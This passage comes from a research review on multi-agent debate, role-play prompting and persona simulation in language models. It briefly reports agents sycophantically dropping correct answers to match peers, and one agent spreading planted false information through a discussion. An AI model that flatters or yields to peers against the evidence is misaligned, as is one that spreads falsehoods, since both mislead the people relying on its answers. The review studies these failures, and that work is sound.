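They compared the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on 8,262 problems with the output of ordinary models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for four kinds of conversational behaviour: asking and answering a question, shifting to another perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. On the same problem, with reasoning of similar length, R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than V3 to ask and answer its own questions, and 21.3 points more likely to shift perspective.

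Gemini also estimated how many perspectives each piece of reasoning contained, gave each a personality profile and a field of expertise, and assigned every word to one of them. It found five in the reasoning on one chemistry problem, including a critical verifier and one that recalled similar reactions. When R1 was rewriting a sentence, its reasoning included the objection that a draft "adds 'deep-seated' which wasn't in the original", which Gemini attributed to a perspective focused on preserving the original meaning.

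To check this method, Kim, Lai and colleagues gave Gemini transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86, where 1 is perfect). It assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. These results show that Gemini can separate real speakers, but every transcript had at least two, so the check doesn't measure how often Gemini would mistake one person's self-corrections, such as "Wait, that can't be right", for a different perspective.

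### Does the internal conversation cause better reasoning?

Kim, Lai and colleagues next changed the behaviour of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler features. One feature becomes active at expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. They strengthened this feature while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles, which require combining given numbers to reach a target.

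Strengthening this feature raised accuracy on Countdown from 27.1% to 54.8%. All four conversational behaviours became more common, as did checking results, backtracking and setting intermediate goals. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature helped much less, though accuracy was still about 4 points higher than with a random non-conversational one. The feature therefore has a causal effect on Countdown accuracy, at least in this model.

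It is less clear that the conversation caused the doubling. The feature also made the model check its work much more often, which would help someone solving Countdown alone too. The accuracy comparison also doesn't hold the length of the reasoning fixed. When Kim, Lai and colleagues suppressed the feature, all four conversational behaviours became less common, but accuracy fell only from 27.1% to 23.8%. The model's ordinary performance on these puzzles therefore depended little on this feature.

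The training experiments instead address whether conversational reasoning develops because it works. Kim, Lai and colleagues trained the small model Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. They rewarded correct answers and the required output format, but not conversation. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and self-questioning and conflict between perspectives became more common. Reconciliation hardly increased, and perspective shifts declined again after about step 160. Self-questioning and conflict increased alongside accuracy, but that alone doesn't show that they caused the improvement.

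In another experiment, one version of the model learned from worked solutions written as dialogues between personas, and another learned from solutions to the same problems written as monologues. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning.

| Model and training step | Started with dialogues | Started with monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
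| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

This is the best evidence that the format matters, because the problems and answers were the same. But dialogues may contain more doubts, checks and failed attempts than a monologue that goes straight to the solution, so a monologue with as much checking would be a better control. For Qwen, the dialogues mainly saved training time, since the version trained without worked solutions eventually caught up.

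Kim, Lai and colleagues don't take a position on whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind that imitates such a discussion. Either way, the perspectives share one context, as they do in one-pass role-play.

### A model trained to reason in dialogue

In *DialogueReason*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the conversation explicit. They used reinforcement learning to train QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-Base-32B to invent a setting and characters for each problem and let the characters discuss it. The trained Qwen2.5-Base-32B set one question in a "Quantum Café" and the next in a "Theoretical Physics Hall" with new characters.

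The tests compared the version trained from QwQ-32B with the original, which reasons in monologue, on three sets of maths and science questions. They also put up to ten unrelated questions into one prompt. The original model sometimes jumped back and forth between these questions, reused a method that didn't fit, or answered only the first one.

| Questions per prompt | All questions: monologue | All questions: dialogue | AIME 2024: monologue | AIME 2024: dialogue |
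|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 86.9% | 74.4% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 83.7% | 84.0% | 58.1% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 77.8% | 81.0% | 35.1% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 75.1% | 78.6% | 26.7% | 37.7% |

With one question per prompt, the dialogue version did slightly worse on all three sets. With three or more, it did better overall and was up to 15 points ahead on the AIME competition problems. Shu and colleagues believe that a new scene and new characters keep the problems from interfering with one another. The results fit that explanation, but only the dialogue version received extra training. A monologue version with the same training might also have improved, especially if it had learned to finish one question before starting the next.

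Asking unrelated questions separately is a simpler way to keep them apart. The original model got 88.1% right that way, compared with 78.6% for the dialogue version when it had to answer ten at a time. Characters are more likely to be useful when a task has several parts that depend on one another and have to stay in one context, but Shu and colleagues didn't test such tasks.

### What this means for role-play prompts

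Neither *Societies of Thought* nor *DialogueReason* shows that a reasoning model will do better if a user asks for a discussion among experts. Their improvements came from changing the model's internal activity or training it, not from prompting. If reasoning models already question and correct themselves while they think, a role-play prompt may ask for something they would have done anyway. The requested discussion also usually appears in the visible answer, after most of the thinking. The model may have reached its conclusion by then, and the discussion would mainly present it.

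A prompt can still help a model that thinks too briefly. Tran and Kiela tested a single agent with an extra instruction, naming no personas, to identify ambiguities in the question, propose interpretations, evaluate them and choose one before answering. On MuSiQue with a budget of 10,000 tokens, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 33.8% to 36.9%, slightly more than debate did, but lowered Qwen3-30B's from 27.1% to 24.8%. Averaged over all models and both question sets, it made almost no difference with budgets of 2,000 tokens or more. Shu and colleagues cite a similar finding by Wen and colleagues (2025), that structured formats such as self-debate help mainly smaller models and can hinder larger ones.

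With a reasoning model, it therefore makes sense to ask first for the work the experts were supposed to do. The travellers could ask the model to add up the costs, check the museum's opening days and compare the dinner reservation with the flight's arrival time. They can verify the results of these tasks more easily than the result of telling the model to be a critic. If they want a second opinion that the first review hasn't influenced, they need a new conversation that contains the plan but not that review.

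## Do the participants agree without having disagreed?

A second opinion is useful because it can differ from the first. In one-pass role-play, the earlier opinions are already in the context, so the later ones may just follow them. Solo Performance Prompting also requires every participant to approve the answer before finishing, so their approval is weak evidence that the answer is right.

### How copying changes a vote

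Let *x* be a question and *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ the votes of three experts. If the votes are independent, the probability of a particular set of votes is

*P*(*v*₁ | *x*) × *P*(*v*₂ | *x*) × *P*(*v*₃ | *x*)

If one model writes them in sequence, it is

*P*(*v*₁ | *x*) × *P*(*v*₂ | *x*, *v*₁) × *P*(*v*₃ | *x*, *v*₁, *v*₂)

Suppose the travellers ask the three experts a yes-or-no question, whether there is time for both the palace and the museum on Tuesday, and each expert is right 60% of the time. If they vote independently, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The experts are unanimous, whether right or wrong, 28% of the time.

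Now suppose the second and third experts each copy the first with probability 0.8 and otherwise vote independently. If the first expert is right, each later one is right with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. If the first is wrong, each later one is right with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. This gives

majority right = 0.6 × (1 − 0.08²) + 0.4 × 0.12² ≈ 0.602

unanimous = 0.6 × 0.92² + 0.4 × 0.88² ≈ 0.818

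| How the later experts vote | Majority is right | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 64.8% | 28.0% | 77.1% |
| Copy the first 80% of the time | 60.2% | 81.8% | 62.1% |
| Copy a right answer 80% of the time, a wrong one 40% | 64.8% | 67.2% | 75.6% |

Copying removes nearly all the benefit of asking three experts and makes them look much more certain. Each expert is still right 60% of the time, so checking them one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem.

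Dependence can also help, because it lets a critic correct an earlier speaker's mistake. In the last row of the table, the later experts are twice as likely to copy a right answer as a wrong one. The majority still does only as well as three independent votes, but the third expert alone is right 69.6% of the time. If the participants really check one another, the last answer is more reliable than a majority vote, which still includes the first expert's uncorrected mistake.

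The copying rates here are invented. Experiments are needed to measure how readily models follow earlier speakers, and whether they follow right answers more often than wrong ones.

### One model writing both sides of a negotiation

*Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compares dialogues that one model wrote alone with dialogues between two separate agents, using two early chat models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B. Each dialogue has two characters with private goals. In one bargaining scenario, a seller offers an antique chair for $100 and the buyer privately aims to get it for $80.

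Zhou and colleagues ran 450 dialogues per model in each of three modes and had GPT-4 score how well the characters achieved their goals. In "script" mode, one model was given both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the whole dialogue at once, as in one-pass role-play. In "agents" mode, each character had its own agent, which was given only that character's goals and secrets. "Mind readers" mode also used two agents but gave each of them both characters' goals and secrets.

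Scripts and mind readers both scored significantly higher than ordinary agents. In bargaining dialogues, 94% of the scripts ended in a sale, compared with 30% of the agents' dialogues. In another task, two strangers at a party had to find out whether they had a friend in common. On average, the mutual friend first came up 13% of the way through the scripts and 39% of the way through the agents' conversations. In one script, a character makes small talk and then asks about Jacob, who happens to be the mutual friend. An agent in the same situation names five people from its list of friends.

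On the friend task, the mind readers did about as well as the scripts, so access to the other character's information seems to explain the scripts' advantage there. On bargaining, they did significantly worse than the scripts despite having the same information, so something else about writing both sides in one generation must also favour a deal. A single writer may steer the story towards a neat ending, but script mode also differed in using a third-person narrator and a single call, so the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

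A buyer should sometimes walk away, so a high rate of sales isn't a sign of good bargaining. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how often people would have closed these deals, so the right figure could lie anywhere between 30% and 94%. Still, travellers who rehearsed haggling in script mode would face a hotelier who almost always agrees in the end. They might not notice, because human raters found the scripts more natural than the agents' wordy and repetitive conversations.

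Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripts and put it back into agents mode. It now closed 93% of the bargaining deals, and raters found its dialogues as natural as the scripts. But it barely improved on the friend task. It had learned the scripts' agreeable style and their habit of asking about one specific person, but it couldn't see the other character's list, so it could only guess names, first "Chris" and then "Demetrius".

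The gap may have changed in size as models improved. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) tests newer models, including Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, as separate agents that must decide which private facts to share. In one of its methods, an extra model call before each agent's turn infers what the other agents believe and intend, using only what that agent has seen. But the paper compares ways of prompting separate agents and doesn't repeat the comparison with a single writer.

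### Do separate copies disagree more?

Separate agents can't copy one another's first answers, because they haven't read them. Their votes can still be less informative than the independent votes in the example, because copies of one model tend to find the same questions hard. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, or 60% overall. Three copies that never communicate are unanimous 55% of the time, but their majority is right only 59.4% of the time, because they mostly make the same mistake on the hard half.

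In a debate, agents share this weakness and also copy each other. Bertalanič and Fortuna, who counted the tokens that debates use, also measured whether debate improved the answers. Each team had ten agents running on the same model, and its final answer was the most common one after three rounds. In one control condition, self-correction, each agent revised its own answer without seeing the others'. In the other, agents read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text has an effect regardless of its subject.

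GSM-Hard contains maths word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains exam questions in physics, maths, logic, econometrics and accounting. All figures are percentages.

| Model and questions | One answer | Debate | Unrelated text | Self-correction | Agents adopting the majority answer | Teams with a right answer somewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 73.4 | 64.5 |
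| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 26.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 58.4 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 85.5 | 74.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Debate often beats a single answer by a wide margin, but self-correction does better than debate in all six rows, so most of the improvement comes from revising and voting rather than from the discussion. Self-correction's lead is statistically significant for Ministral on both sets and for Qwen on MMLU-Hard, but not for Llama on either. Debate also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, according to the paper's cost table (2.1 to 3.4 in the text).

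Even when each Qwen agent saw only two others instead of nine, it adopted the majority answer 69.4% of the time on GSM-Hard. The agents also tended to follow the most confident agent, whose answer the program always listed first.

These adoption rates don't show how much damage conformity does, because they include agents that followed a majority that was right. Bertalanič and Fortuna's figures don't support their claim that adoption of the majority answer is the strongest predictor of how many correct answers a team discards. The largest loss, 32.3 percentage points, is for Ministral on GSM-Hard, where agents followed the majority least. Agents there that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others, yet the team ended up agreeing less than with self-correction, which looks more like confusion than conformity.

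The last column may also count teams that had the right answer by luck. Each MMLU-Hard question has four options, so at least one of ten agents guessing at random would pick the right one 94% of the time. The GSM-Hard figures are more convincing because a random guess is very unlikely to match a large number.

All three models are small. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, tested two larger ones, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, in debates of five rounds. They studied agents that agree too readily with one another. They call this sycophancy, a term that usually describes a model agreeing too readily with its user. Their "disagreement collapse rate" is how often the agents failed to end up unanimous on the right answer, counting only questions on which the agents at first disagreed and at least one of them was right.

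| Debaters | MMLU-Pro: accuracy | MMLU-Pro: collapse rate | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | CommonsenseQA: collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen, no debate | 66.5 | – | 85.5 | – |
| Two Qwens | 66.6 | 62.7 | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| Three Qwens | 72.1 | 31.7 | 85.6 | 43.4 |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 65.8 | 55.3 | 81.0 | 80.4 |
| Two Qwens, one Llama | 73.0 | 27.5 | 85.9 | 43.3 |
| Two Qwens and a judge | 71.1 | 45.8 | 86.7 | 41.3 |

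When one of two debaters is right and the other is wrong, tossing a coin to choose the answer both adopt would give a collapse rate of 50%. Every pair without a judge had a higher rate. In some of these failures the debaters still disagreed at the end, so not every failure involved giving in. Adding a third debater helped a great deal, and on MMLU-Pro three Qwen debaters scored almost six points higher than a single Qwen agent. Yao and colleagues summarise debate as less accurate than a single agent, which is true of only some of their setups. They didn't compare three debaters with a vote among three separate answers, and such a vote might have produced the same gain.

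To see why agents gave up right answers, the researchers had GPT-5-mini rate how far each agent echoed the others without reasoning of its own. On CommonsenseQA, this rating correlated at 0.90 with how often agents abandoned a right answer. The two measures overlap, though, because the rating instructions list changing an answer to match another agent as a sign of sycophancy, and an agent that drops a right answer has often done that.

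### What gets lost on the way to agreement

A group can also agree because its members stop mentioning facts that complicate the question. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with more recent models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5). They took 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news topics, broke the background of each into short factual statements, and used GPT-5 to mark those that could change a reader's judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial position of yes or no. The agents then discussed the issue for three rounds.

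Before the discussion, the agents' statements together contained nearly all the critical facts. By the end, between 22% and more than 72% of these facts no longer appeared in any agent's statement, depending on the model, the topic and who could read whose statements. Meanwhile, the agents' positions became more alike.

In a test with GPT-4.1 on news topics, agents that all read one another's messages dropped 67.8% of the critical facts over three rounds. Agents that never read one another's messages still dropped 19.2%, so part of the loss came from repeated rewriting. In the Lisbon example, the budget expert might mention the city tax in the first round, but by the third round all three experts might write only that the plan is affordable.

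Wan and colleagues counted the facts that agents mentioned, not the facts available to them. A final statement normally leaves out details, and an agent may have considered a fact without repeating it. Human annotators also agreed only moderately about which facts were critical. Still, anyone who reads only the final statement, including another agent, can't use a fact that it omits.

The omissions sometimes accompanied worse judgments. Wan and colleagues selected moral cases on which people largely agreed and that a single model judged correctly when given all the facts. After a discussion, the group misjudged 19.2% of them. Because the study included only cases the single model had judged correctly, any second attempt would probably have produced some errors.

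The group's final position usually matched the answer that the same model gave when asked without a discussion. For most models and discussion structures, the two matched 65% to 76% of the time, compared with about 50% for random yes-or-no guesses. Although the agents started with different facts and positions, they tended to return to the model's default opinion. Consensus among copies of a single model may therefore provide little more information than asking the model once.

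One persistent agent can also shift the group. Wan and colleagues gave one GPT-4.1 agent false information to defend. In discussions where every agent read every other agent's contributions, 58.9% of the final outputs included the false information. GPT-4.1 had recognised all of these falsehoods when it had the full article.

### When seeing earlier ideas is useful

Dependence weakens a vote, but it can make a list of ideas more varied. Suppose five separate agents running the same model each suggest one outing near Lisbon. The model suggests a famous monastery half the time, a second place 20% of the time, and three others 10% of the time each. On average, the five agents produce 2.9 different places, because none has the others' suggestions in its context. One model writing a list of five has its earlier suggestions in context and can avoid repeating them.

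This is an argument for generating ideas in one context, or at least for giving separate agents different themes before they start. A single context doesn't guarantee variety, because a model that has just written "monastery" may go on to "cathedral" and "convent". Agents that read one another's output can also get stuck on one theme.

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Chen, Tong and colleagues measured this with more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics, mostly from teams running on DeepSeek-V3. They used the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of clearly different ideas in a set. It is 1 if all the ideas are identical and *n* if *n* ideas have nothing in common. When human experts compared pairs of sets, the score matched their choice of the more varied set 87% of the time.

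Larger teams added little. As the number of agents rose from three to seven, the team's score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total score rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3, or a fifth of an idea.

The roles made a bigger difference. Teams of early-career researchers scored 8.08, while teams of experts from different fields scored 4.65, even though the experts had the most varied backgrounds. Chen and colleagues suggest that the experts settled on safe generalities they could all accept. A language model still rated the experts' proposals higher for quality, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88.

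In a further test in which all agents spoke as equals, senior personas produced more varied proposals than junior ones, which suggests that junior personas are not inherently more creative. Chen and colleagues therefore blame the combination of expertise and hierarchy. They also found that ideas became somewhat more varied during each discussion, but separate discussions of the same topic ended with similar ideas. A user who reads only one transcript could miss how similar the proposals from other discussions would be.

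Their comparisons are mainly between different kinds of team, so they don't show that a team produces less variety than one model with a list of its earlier ideas. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) is more encouraging about group creativity. It compared 4,541 ideas from teams of agents with 341 from human teams on six problem-solving tasks. The agents' ideas were more creative than the human teams' by 1.5 standard deviations, a very large difference. The agent teams also beat single agents.

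That study found that both kinds of team had more creative ideas when their conversations ranged widely instead of staying on one theme. This fits Chen and colleagues' results better than the headline findings suggest, because one study measures the quality of the ideas and the other measures how much they differ. Five excellent proposals for the same trip to the monastery would score well on quality and badly on difference.

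### Remedies for false agreement

The simplest remedy is to collect every participant's first answer before any of them reads another's. Chen and colleagues tested the nominal group technique, a procedure from human meetings in which each participant writes down ideas privately before the discussion. It produced the most varied ideas at the start. Splitting the agents into subgroups sustained criticism better later in the discussion.

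These results come mainly from DeepSeek-V3. With o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subgroups seemed to reduce variety, but the agents' roles also differed between the conditions. GPT-5.1's ideas stayed within a narrow range under every arrangement Chen and colleagues tried. Private drafts can protect differences between agents only if the copies would write noticeably different things in the first place.

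One-pass role-play can't use this remedy, because every draft goes into the same context. In a role-switching conversation, the software would have to make separate calls for the first answers and add them to the shared history afterwards. It should also record the votes before the discussion starts. Agreement among first answers is evidence, even if shared training weakens it, while agreement after a discussion may mostly reflect who spoke first. For questions with a single correct answer, Bertalanič and Fortuna's results suggest not letting the agents read one another's answers at all.

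Another common remedy is to tell one participant to disagree. Yao and colleagues wrote eight personas, from a "troublemaker" who argues independently to a "peacemaker" who puts harmony first, and tried all the pairings. On CommonsenseQA, two Qwen models scored between 81.98% and 83.87%, and two peacemakers scored lowest. Without personas, the models scored 83.62%. The best of 45 settings therefore added 0.25 percentage points, which probably overstates the benefit because the researchers picked that setting using the same questions.

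Yao and colleagues recommend mixing agreeable personas with troublemakers. However, when Qwen debated Llama on CommonsenseQA, two troublemakers scored highest, at 82.06%, compared with 81.00% without personas. The experiments provide stronger support for avoiding very agreeable personas than for any particular mixture.

A contrarian role can prevent agreement without making the discussion better. In *The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025), two agents running on the small model Llama 3.2 3B debated 362 controversial topics, one as an analyst and the other as an ethicist. Nobody told them to agree, but their final positions had an average similarity of 0.88 out of a maximum of 1. Two contrarian agents converged less consistently, but a moderator instructed to build consensus brought them closer together.

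The contrarians ran on a different model, gpt-oss-20B, so the role may not explain the whole difference. Reza's measure also compares the meaning of whole texts, so two opposite opinions about the same tax could still score as quite similar. But the moderator comparison used the same model and the same contrarian role throughout, which suggests that a moderator can undo the dissent assigned to participants.

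Wan and colleagues found that agents told to be stubborn kept more varied positions but lost facts at nearly the same rate as the others. An agent can keep voting no long after it stops mentioning its reasons. Assigned dissent is therefore most useful when the instructions require a specific objection that someone can check, such as a closed museum or a wrong total. It also depends on the model keeping to the role, which the next section examines.

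Using different models addresses the shared mistakes that no arrangement of identical copies can remove. In *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue for combining models because no single model adequately represents the variety of data, skills and people, and further training can't easily fix this. But theirs is a position paper, and the measured gains so far are small. In Yao and colleagues' debates, replacing one of three Qwens with a Llama raised accuracy by 0.9 points on MMLU-Pro and 0.3 on CommonsenseQA. In the two-agent debates without a judge, the mixed pair was less accurate than two Qwens.

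In Wan and colleagues' discussions of news, the choice of models probably mattered more for preserving facts than mixing them did. A team of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts after three rounds, compared with 35.7% for a team of three GPT versions. But when each model worked only with copies of itself, and every agent read all the others, GPT-4.1 kept 32.2%, Gemini 64.8% and Qwen 71.5%. The mixed team did only slightly better than the average of these three, 56.2%, and worse than Qwen alone.

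In Yao and colleagues' experiments, adding a judge that picks between the debaters' answers helped pairs of debaters more than personas did. With two Qwen models, the judge raised accuracy by 4.5 points on MMLU-Pro and 3 points on CommonsenseQA. Changing how agreeable the judge was made little difference. The fall in the collapse rate overstates the benefit, because a judge only has to choose the right answer, whereas without a judge every debater has to accept it.

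None of these remedies stops facts from disappearing. Wan and colleagues proposed a shared record of evidence and caveats that agents would have to consult before reaching a consensus, but they didn't test it. A program could keep this record outside the conversation and attach it to every message, so the agents would still see the city tax after they had all stopped mentioning it.

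## Does the model keep to the roles it plays?

Telling one participant to disagree helps only if the model keeps writing that participant as someone who disagrees. Suppose the critic of the Lisbon plan calls it too rushed, then praises its pace two turns later, although nobody has changed the plan. This is persona drift, the loss of an assigned role's views or manner. In the haggling exercise, the hotelier might settle on exactly 900 euros, the travellers' secret limit. That would suggest leakage, in which the model uses knowledge that the character doesn't have. The model might also recommend the same plan whatever the experts say, in which case the discussion is decorative because it didn't produce the answer.

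Drifting out of a role and holding a discussion that doesn't affect the answer need different tests, because either can happen without the other. A critic may, for example, stay in character throughout a discussion that changes nothing. Most of the evidence on drift comes from agents with separate instructions. Whether it applies to one model playing every role in a single pass has to be inferred, and that inference depends on what each agent could read.

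### Simulated partisans and the model's own opinion

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) asked simulated Republicans and Democrats to discuss gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A model wrote life stories for 40 agents on each side. A third participant, the default agent, got only the instruction "You are an American", so its opinions roughly show the model's own leaning. Before the debate and after each round, every agent rated the problem's seriousness from 0 to 10. The researchers kept these ratings out of the conversation.

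With GPT-3.5, the default agent held its position and the partisan agents moved towards it, mostly in the first round. The default agent leaned towards the Democrats on every topic except immigration, so the Republican agents shifted their positions a lot. Two smaller models behaved similarly.

The simulated Republicans also became more moderate when they talked only to other Republicans, with no default agent present, so ordinary compromise between opponents may not explain the shift. By contrast, groups of like-minded Labour or Conservative supporters in England became more polarised in a study by Hobolt and colleagues (2023), which Taubenfeld and colleagues cite.

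To test whether the model's leaning was responsible, the researchers changed it. They put 100 political questions to a Republican agent running on Mistral 7B, collected 20 answers to each, and trained the model on the 2,000 answers. They then repeated the debates with the original life stories. All three agents, including the Democrat, now treated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on a Democrat's answers had the opposite effect.

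With the most effective training method, the default agent's final rating of racism fell from 8.4 to 0.4, while the model's score on the MMLU exam fell only from 59.0% to 57.0%, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the change. A role description therefore doesn't stop the model's own stance from affecting an agent's ratings. The experiment is less informative about drift during a conversation, because the training shifted the agents' ratings overall, not just how they changed between rounds.

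At each turn, the model received the speaker's own story and the full conversation so far. The simulation proposition applies to this arrangement, so the results should carry over to a role-switching conversation in which the software replaces the role instructions at every turn. In one-pass role-play, the model also has the other characters' descriptions in context, which could sharpen or blur the differences between the characters.

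### Private answers before and after a discussion

An agent that agrees with the group during a discussion may still give its old answer in private. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, therefore questioned agents alone before and after a group chat. Each agent ran on GPT-3.5 with its own instructions, represented a country and answered survey questions about international relations. The researchers dropped agents whose first answers didn't fit the real survey results for their country, then formed groups of five.

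They looked for three kinds of inconstancy:

- **Conformity:** in the chat, an agent expresses a teammate's opinion that matches neither of its own private answers.
- **Confabulation:** its final private answer matches neither its first answer nor anything anyone proposed in the chat.
- **Impersonation:** it speaks as a different nationality.

Confabulations made up 15.59% of final answers after debates and 8.85% after collaborative discussions. Impersonation occurred in 3.12% of debate messages and 0.26% of collaborative ones. Both were more common in debates, even though the debating agents had instructions to stand firm and keep their personas. Impersonation often occurred when the previous message mentioned another country. The researchers searched only for phrases such as "As an X agent" with the wrong nationality, so they probably missed subtler cases.

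The agent that opened the discussion sometimes dropped its private opinion before anyone had spoken, knowing only which countries the others represented. Baltaji and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't clearly separate an agent's role from the rest of the text in its context, so the names of other participants also prompt opinions associated with them. If so, one-pass role-play should be at least as vulnerable, because its context describes all the participants.

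However, the paper's figures for debates suggest that much of the change wasn't a response to pressure from a majority.

| Private answers before the debate | Which agents | Gave a different private answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | All five | 29.0% |
| Four against one | The four | 46.4% |
| Four against one | The one | 53.5% |
| Three against two | The three | 54.4% |
| Three against two | The two | 58.9% |
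| All five differ | All five | 81.2% |

Even in unanimous groups, 29% of agents changed their answers. A lone dissenter changed its answer only 7 percentage points more often than the four agents who outnumbered it. A control group that answered twice without a discussion would show how much of this switching is due to randomness in GPT-3.5's answers. Baltaji and colleagues also mention randomness as a possible explanation for the confabulations.

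### Simulated groups compared with real ones

People also change their minds in discussions, so a shift in opinion isn't necessarily a fault. For a human comparison, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, recruited people in the United States to discuss 107 controversial topics in groups of four. They kept complete records from 2,788 people in 697 groups. Each person privately rated a statement on a six-point scale, wrote short posts and chatted with each of the other three in turn, then rated the statement again.

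The researchers then built an agent to stand in for each person and gave it that person's demographic details, first opinion and reasons, and first post. Each agent had its own context, with only the messages it had seen so far. The table shows the average change in the standard deviation of opinions within a group. A more negative number means the group's opinions converged more.

| | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B trained on human discussions |
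|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Private ratings | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.06 |

In private, the untrained agents converged more than three times as much as people did. The difference in public is weaker evidence, because it is smaller than the reported standard errors (0.17 for people and 0.14 for the model). Training on real discussions brought the agents much closer to human behaviour, although in private they then converged slightly less than people did. Two other small models also improved with this training.

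Chuang and colleagues found that the untrained agents reacted too strongly to their partners' opinions. In one example, a person who distrusted mainstream news still called it very biased in the last round, but the untrained agent playing that person said it had changed its mind and moved from one end of the scale to the other. Taubenfeld and colleagues, whose Republican agents moderated without an opponent, give a different explanation, but both could be true.

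### Roles that don't control behaviour

An agent can fail to keep to its role without drifting from it, if it never acts on the role at all. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, surveyed agents individually about their preferences and their openness to persuasion. They then paired the agents for conversations, and another model scored the agreement in each conversation from 1 to 5. The agents had separate instructions and ran on nine open-weight models with up to 12 billion parameters.

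The stated preferences had some effect. With Gemma 3 12B, average agreement was 3.76 when two agents had identical preferences and 1.90 when their preferences were as far apart as possible. But two agents that disliked the same thing agreed much less than two that liked the same thing (2.6 against 4.8). Among the most strongly opposed pairs, the agents that had described themselves as least open to persuasion agreed the most. For each of the four more detailed tests, no more than one of the nine models passed.

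Some of these tests are very strict. In one, a model fails if agents with identical preferences show a statistically significant difference in agreement between topics, and in a large enough sample even a trivial difference is significant. The expected results also come from theories of human behaviour, without a matching experiment on people. But the gap between shared likes and shared dislikes is too large for these limitations to explain.

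The result is a reason to be cautious about checking a role by questioning the character. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, a judge model writes five multiple-choice questions based on a speaker's background. The speaker answers them during the conversation, from a prompt that includes the background again. An agent could look up the answers to the factual questions there, even if the background has little influence on what it says in the rest of the conversation.

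### Many personas, few personalities

Different role descriptions may produce nearly the same character, which Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call persona collapse in *The Chameleon's Limit*. If so, the roles may have few differences to lose through drift. The researchers gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. The personas completed a 44-item personality questionnaire, judged 131 moral scenarios and introduced themselves. The personas never interacted, so conformity can't explain the results.

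To measure how much human variety the personas reproduced, the researchers counted how many of 2,058 real people had at least one simulated person whose questionnaire answers were close to their own. The share ranged from 6% to 80%, depending on the model. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 raised the share only slightly.

Qwen3-4B gave the same answer for every persona in 17 of the 131 moral scenarios. A persona's assigned political ideology explained no more than 0.5% of the variation in moral judgments in any model.

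Models that followed the assigned personality traits closely tended to exaggerate them. In every model with a correlation above 0.9 between assigned and measured traits, personas assigned a high level of a trait differed from those assigned a low level by more than six standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues note that psychologists call a difference of two "huge". That standard is somewhat unfair because it is based on ordinary groups of people, and people selected for opposite extremes of a trait would differ more. Still, Qwen3-32B's gap of 13.7 standard deviations means that personas assigned the same level varied very little compared with the difference between levels.

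Role-play training on literary characters made the collapse worse, reducing the share of human neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 8B reached from 47% to 16%. Chuang and colleagues' training had a better effect on the same base model, but they used real conversations and measured convergence within groups. Learning to play vivid characters may not help a model represent ordinary people.

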